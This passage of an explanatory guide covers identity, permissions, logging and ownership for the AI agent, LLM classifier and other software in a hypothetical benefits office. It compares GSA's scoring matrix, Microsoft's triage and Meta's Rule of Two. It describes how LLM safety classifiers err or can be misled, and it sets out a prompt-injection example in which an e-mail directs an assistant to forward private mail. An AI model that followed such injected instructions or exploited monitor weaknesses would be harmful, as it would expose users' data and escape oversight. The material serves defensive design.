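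*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested how often LLM judges changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. The smallest model did so in 32% of cases and stronger models in roughly 12% to 15%. The office needs to record the model version and check which model actually answered. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but another model takes over if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, sometimes the one whose actions need review.

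The **policy text** includes any examples in the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a set of examples weighted towards acceptance pushed a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. An equal weighting towards rejection had no comparable effect. The text can also change without anyone at the office editing it, because organisations that keep Anthropic's default rules receive new versions with software updates. The office should therefore record a hash of the complete text, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one character did.

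Auto mode's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with careful reasoning. The first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of dangerous ones. With both steps, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Suppose the office's classifier had the same error rates, and 100 of 10,000 proposals were wrong. Using the first step alone would refer about 842 correct proposals to caseworkers and allow about seven wrong ones, while using both steps would refer about 40 correct proposals and allow 17 wrong ones.

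A classifier's configuration covers what it can read, how much it reasons and whether it has tools. When Anthropic let its classifier read the AI agent's messages and search results, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

For the wrong record, the log entry might look like this:

```
time:           2026-11-16 10:42:07 UTC
component:      case-classifier, copy 2
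called by:      orchestrator
case:           5023
item:           proposal 88214, change of monthly income
also read:      e-mail 61907
not supplied:   AI agent's search results
model:          supplier-llm-4.1 (version that answered)
policy:         income-changes, version 12, hash 9f2c41d7
threshold:      refer if probability of "refer" is 0.20 or more
configuration:  settings file 31, no tools, no memory
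result:         probability of "refer" 0.11, label "allow"
```

An investigator could see from this entry that the classifier never received the search results, so it had no direct evidence that two claimants shared a name. The office should also keep the exact proposal and e-mail, because small differences in the input can change the verdict. Across twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median LLM judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per hundred than chance would explain.

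A written explanation would also help, but an investigator should not rely on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that an LLM judge that gives its score first may then invent reasons to justify that score.

### When a classifier becomes an agent

The obvious improvement after this error would be to let the classifier search the claimant records, and there is evidence that this would help. OpenAI found that an automated code reviewer caught more real problems, and that more of its warnings were correct, when it could search the whole codebase and run code.

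If the office had the orchestrator run the same name search for every proposal and attach the results, the classifier would still be reading one prompt and returning one label. If the LLM could instead decide what to look up, read the results and search again, it would be an agent under the IETF draft and probably within the scope of NIST's project. It would also need its own permission to read claimant records. OpenAI's reviewer can already make checks of this kind, so "agent" is a reasonable name for it.

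Memory alone would not make the classifier an agent under most of the definitions, but would make it harder to audit. If the classifier kept notes on earlier cases, the same model, policy and proposal could produce "refer" in March and "allow" in November. The log entry would then also have to identify the notes.

Most of the remaining doubt about whether the classifier is an agent would disappear if it could search for the right claimant, correct the AI agent's proposal and write the new income to the database. It would then meet CAISI's definition, because its choices would have lasting effects outside the system, and it would fit the European Commission's description of an agent. It would also be approving its own changes, so the office would need another component or a caseworker to check them.

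## How can an organisation decide which components need an identity?

An organisation can decide whether a component needs an identity by asking how much harm it could do, without first settling whether it is an agent. US federal agencies have had a scoring method for this since 2021. Applied to the benefits office, the method gives most components strong protection but can leave the classifier with no identity.

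### The memorandum behind the method

The method grew out of M-19-17, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*. In it, Vought (2019) told agencies to manage the digital identities of devices, non-person entities and automated technologies, including AI. Each identity must be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and agencies must be able to update, revoke and destroy its credentials. The policy is still in force outside national security systems. OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) lists it among the policies agencies should follow.

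Vought did not explain how to tell which programs need an identity, and agencies improvised. Many put software through the process they used for new employees, which could mean recording a program's work station. Others ran software on shared accounts. Medved and Myers write in *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?* that some of these accounts had excessive privileges.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, wrote the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) with a committee of federal security officials. The playbook is now in version 1.3 (April 2025). A "digital worker" is a software tool, application or agent that performs a business task much as a person would and uses AI or other autonomous decision-making. Since the term covers both tools and agents, an agency does not have to decide which of the two a component is.

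The playbook is not official policy, and agencies may adapt it, although the latest version contains many instructions with the words "SHALL" and "MANDATORY".

### Six factors and four levels

An agency scores each digital worker on six factors and adds up the scores. If more than one description within a factor applies, the agency uses the highest score.

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1. Supervision | Attended by a person: 0. Unattended: 10 |
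| 2. Most sensitive data it can access | Public data: 0. Operational data, or a little data on individuals that does not identify them: 5. Personal or health information: 55. Critical operational data, data that could affect life, health or safety, or very large volumes of operational data: 90 |
| 3. Networks | None: 0. Internal or external: 5. Both: 10 |
| 4. Impact of its output | General internal business: 5. Outside organisations or public reporting, but no critical decisions: 25. Mission-critical operations, health or safety, national security and the like: 90 |
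| 5. System accounts | None: 0. Standard: 10. One administrator account: 35. Several administrator accounts: 40 |
| 6. Acting on its own insights | Does not act: 0. Acts after human review: 5. Acts without review: 10 |

The total determines the level of potential harm, and the level determines how carefully the agency should manage the digital worker:

| Total | Level | Identity | Authentication | Responsible people reconfirm their roles |
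|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35 | Low | Optional | A password may be enough | Not required |
| 36–55 | Moderate | Expected | Multi-factor | Every year |
| 56–90 | High | Expected | Phishing-resistant, with keys that cannot leave the hardware | Every year |
| 91 or more | Critical | Expected | As for High | Every six months |

Some answers also set a minimum level. Access to personal data makes a digital worker at least High, and an administrator account makes it at least Moderate. A score of 90 on either factor makes it Critical.

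GSA works through two examples. One program collects COVID-19 data from state government websites for a map. It runs unattended, uses both networks and has a standard account, but the data are public and the program takes no action:

10 + 0 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 0 = 35

It therefore needs no unique identity, though the agency should reassess it whenever the code changes. The other program recommends diagnoses and treatments at a government hospital. It never acts on its recommendations either, but it reads health records and its output affects patients' safety:

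10 + 55 + 5 + 90 + 10 + 0 = 170

### A sponsor and a custodian

At the Moderate level and above, each digital worker has a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is responsible for its compliance, decides who may access it and answers questions from the agency's leaders. At the Critical level, GSA suggests that the sponsor be a chief information officer, a chief information security officer or someone equivalent. The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs the digital worker from day to day, which includes changing its passwords, tracking its inputs and outputs, and overseeing any retraining of the model.

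In the benefits office, the head of claims could sponsor the AI agent and a systems administrator could be its custodian. When the claimant with the reduced payment called, the administrator would find out what the agent had read and changed, and the head of claims would answer for those actions. These two jobs roughly match the two meanings of accountability that NIST has collected, which are tracing an action and answering for it.

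GSA wants custodians to have about as much access as the digital workers they look after, which could create a new risk. If the orchestrator had several administrator accounts, its custodian would need similar access, and an attacker would have a second way to get it.

GSA also recommends individual user accounts for digital workers, because service and group accounts make them harder to distinguish from other software. Some identity systems require a first and last name, so the hospital's program is called "Diagnosis DW01". By contrast, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to give agents distinct identities but not to treat those identities like employees'. Either approach would keep the AI agent's actions separate from a caseworker's, and the choice between them matters less than whether anyone else uses the same account.

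### Scoring the benefits office

Suppose the office rates its components' output as affecting only general internal business. The spam filter and the AI agent read personal data, use both networks and have standard accounts. The orchestrator sees only case numbers and labels. The classifier runs on an isolated server and has no account. The totals, in the order of the six factors, are:

| Component | Sum | Level |
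|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 10 + 55 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 100 | Critical |
| AI agent | 10 + 55 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 100 | Critical |
| Orchestrator with a standard account | 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 45 | Moderate |
| Orchestrator with several administrator accounts | 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 40 + 10 = 75 | High |
| Classifier, if a label is not an action | 10 + 55 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 70 | High |
| Classifier, if a label is an action | 10 + 55 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 10 = 80 | High |

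The spam filter gets the same score as the AI agent, although only the AI agent can change a case record. More than half of each score comes from handling personal data. In an office where nearly all software handles such data, the score does little to show which components need the most attention.

The orchestrator's score depends on whether a case number is personal data. Vought repeats the government's definition, which includes information that can identify someone when combined with other information linked to that person. A case number seems to qualify, since anyone with access to the database can use it to look up the claimant. If it does, the orchestrator with a standard account would get 55 points for data instead of 5, which would raise its total to 95 and its rating from Moderate to Critical.

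Now suppose the office removes personal data from everything the classifier reads, leaving operational details such as the type of change. The classifier's score falls to:

10 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 20

If the classifier's label counts as an action, the score is 30. Either way the level is Low, so the classifier may go without an identity. But an "allow" still puts a change into effect without anyone reviewing it. Removing the names would also make the classifier less likely to flag a proposal that concerned the wrong person. It would protect claimants' privacy, but the office would also lose its reason to keep track of a component that affects their payments.

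### How serious is a wrong payment?

These results assume that the output affects only general internal business, which is hard to defend when an error reduces someone's income. The next rating up, 25, is for effects on outside organisations and public reporting, and public-facing chatbots are one example. The highest, 90, includes an agency's mission-critical operations, and a benefits office's mission is to pay the right people the right amount. GSA tells agencies to consider the worst case.

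| Component | Output rated 5 | Output rated 25 | Output rated 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 100, Critical | 120, Critical | 185, Critical |
| AI agent | 100, Critical | 120, Critical | 185, Critical |
| Orchestrator with a standard account | 45, Moderate | 65, High | 130, Critical |
| Orchestrator with several administrator accounts | 75, High | 95, Critical | 160, Critical |
| Classifier, label not an action | 70, High | 90, High | 155, Critical |
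| Classifier, label an action | 80, High | 100, Critical | 165, Critical |
| Classifier without personal data, label not an action | 20, Low | 40, Moderate | 105, Critical |
| Classifier without personal data, label an action | 30, Low | 50, Moderate | 115, Critical |

At a score of 25, every component needs an identity, and at 90, every component is Critical. Giving every component the highest rating keeps the office from overlooking the classifier, but the score then no longer helps the office set priorities.

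The office could rate components separately, for example by giving the AI agent and the classifier 90 and the filter 25. But it would have to work out how each output affects claimants, including outputs that take effect through other software. GSA's matrix leaves this, the difficult part of the decision, to the agency's judgement.

### Twenty points for autonomy

Only the first and sixth factors, supervision and acting on insights, measure autonomy. Together they account for at most 20 of the 250 possible points, or 8%.

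GSA chose this weighting deliberately. Before the playbook came out, Daria Medved of GSA said in a webinar that agencies had a "mental barrier" about leaving bots unattended. Federal News Network reported that Medved considered this step "very minor" compared with which data and systems a bot could access and how much damage it could do.

There is a good case for giving autonomy a low weight. A supervised program with several administrator accounts can do much more harm than an unattended one that can read only public websites. Autonomy is also easy to misjudge, since an approval step may be a formality. With a low weight, an agency can't reduce a dangerous program's score much just by adding a person who clicks "approve".

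Adding the points together is harder to justify. Expected harm is roughly the size of a possible error multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. If a caseworker caught half of the AI agent's errors, the expected harm would halve, but the agent's score would fall only from 100 to 95, and it would still be Critical. Supervision also lowers the score by the same number of points for a program that draws maps as for one that changes payments.

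For deciding who needs an identity, supervision may matter in another way. Suppose a caseworker uses an offline AI program to summarise an application and watches it throughout. The program has no account and takes no action, but it reads personal data:

0 + 55 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 60

That makes it High, so it needs a sponsor, a custodian and a key held in hardware, even though the caseworker is present and can answer for the result. Nobody is present when the overnight script runs, so its log entries should not name an employee. The script would score 95, but it may not count as a digital worker because people wrote all of its rules.

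The low weight for autonomy is therefore reasonable when an agency decides how strongly to protect a component's credentials, because a thief who steals them gains the component's access no matter how closely the component is supervised. But the same weighting is a poor guide to how much supervision the component needs. An agency that used one total for both decisions could protect an AI agent's credentials well and still let the agent change payments unchecked.

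### Microsoft's triage

Microsoft uses no score. Microsoft's *Triage workload identities as agent candidates* is for organisations that already have many workload identities and want to know which to move to the company's identity framework for agents. After listing the identities that behave like agents, an organisation asks whether each one:

- operates autonomously across trust boundaries, such as between its own systems and an outside service
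- accesses sensitive data
- holds privileged permissions
- lacks controls over its lifecycle, such as a process for retiring it.

The organisation then moves the identity to the agent framework, leaves it under the existing rules, or decommissions it. An identity with minimal permissions for a single resource may be better left under the existing rules. Microsoft warns that moving every identity would add complexity without a matching gain in security.

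The office's AI agent is a clear candidate because it reads strangers' e-mails and handles sensitive data. An orchestrator with permanent administrator access is too, even if it follows fixed rules, provided the office listed it as agent-like software. The office would decommission the supplier's forgotten key.

Under the fourth question, a program can, oddly, become a stronger candidate for treatment as an agent because the organisation has managed it badly. That is sensible as a security measure, but it is weak evidence about the program itself.

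Microsoft's method also starts from existing identities. The classifier has no account, so it would never appear on the list. A shared account would appear only once, however many programs used it. GSA's method avoids both problems by starting from the software.

### Meta's Rule of Two

GSA's matrix has no factor for whether a component reads text from strangers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this one of three properties:

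- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in text that an AI model reads. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation must have another reliable way to check them.

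Meta's example of an e-mail assistant shows why combinations of abilities matter. An attacker sends a message with instructions to collect the user's private e-mails and forward them. The attack works only if the assistant can read the message, access the inbox and send something out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack, whereas in GSA's matrix it only lowers the total.

The office's AI agent has all three properties. It reads applicants' e-mails, searches claimants' records and changes them. The office cannot limit the agent to trusted senders, because anyone may apply, and the agent cannot do its job without the records. The remaining option is to restrict its power to make changes, for example by having a caseworker approve each new income figure.

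The classifier probably does not provide the check that Meta requires, because it also reads the applicant's e-mail, and the same hidden instructions could mislead both models. Meta is researching "oversight agents" to provide such a check, but for now it prefers human approval and conventional software controls.

A fixed orchestrator that sees only case numbers and labels lacks the first property. The spam filter arguably has all three, since it reads junk mail, sees private messages and moves them. But prompt injection is a weakness of LLMs, and the filter doesn't contain one. The rule therefore separates the AI agent from the filter, while GSA's score does not.

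Meta's rule determines when to supervise an agent, not whether to give it an identity. The rule also has a narrow scope, and Meta notes that following it does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as picking the wrong record.

### What organisations do now

Few organisations seem to have reached the point of choosing between these methods. The most detailed figures come from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how their organisations identify an AI agent when it acts:

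| How the AI agent appears | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. Each share counts organisations, not agents, so a company that gave one agent its own identity and ran fifty on a shared account could appear in both rows. The 36% may also understate the use of separate identities, because a workload identity can belong to a single agent.

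The survey is not fully independent. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) discloses that Aembit, which sells identity management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The headline also slightly overstates the data. Baron's figure of 68% covers everyone who could not distinguish agents from humans "very clearly", and 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it.

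Nine per cent of these organisations had no clear owner for agents' identity and access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 15% of respondents did not know who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. Only a minority of organisations based an agent's access on the agent's own permissions, so an agent can have its own identity and still act with a person's permissions.

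A separate survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that many organisations also lack other safeguards. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 74% of organisations surveyed were deploying AI systems that need credentials, but no single safeguard, such as approvals, sandboxing or audit trails, was used by more than 40%.

### Four decisions for each component

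The benefits office could use parts of all three methods if it made separate decisions about identity, permissions, logging and ownership:

1. List every component, with or without AI, and write down the worst result it can cause before someone or something else makes an independent decision. OpenAI calls this the "maximum completed effect". For the classifier, it is a wrong payment.
2. Give a component its own credentials if it requests access to a protected system, or if other software must verify that an output came from it. The AI agent needs credentials for the first reason. The classifier needs them for the second, so that the case database can reject a forged "allow". For anything else, a unique name in the log is enough. GSA's score can help decide how strongly to protect the credentials.
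3. Set permissions according to the task, since a valid credential should not authorise everything a system allows. If a component with an LLM has all three of Meta's properties, remove one or require approval.
4. Log every output that can change what happens to a person, even if the component that produced it has no credentials. Link the entry to the original request, the version of the component and the final effect.
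5. Name an owner for every component, including simple tools. Where the worst result is serious, appoint both a sponsor and a custodian.
6. Repeat these steps when the code, model, data, permissions or approval process changes.

For the office, the decisions might look like this:

| Component | Identity | Permissions | Log | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Mail server account, or only a name if the e-mail provider runs it | Deliver and quarantine mail | Each quarantined message and its score | Mail administrator |
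| Orchestrator | Own key, held in hardware | Open cases and request access to one case at a time | Each handover | Manager of the case system |
| AI agent | Own key for each running copy | Read and propose changes to the assigned case; a caseworker approves new income figures | What it read, searched for and changed | Head of claims, with a systems administrator as custodian |
| Classifier | Own key for signing labels | No access to case records | Input, version and label | A manager who does not also run the AI agent |
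| Overnight script | Own account | Recalculate payments | Each amount it changes | Head of payments |
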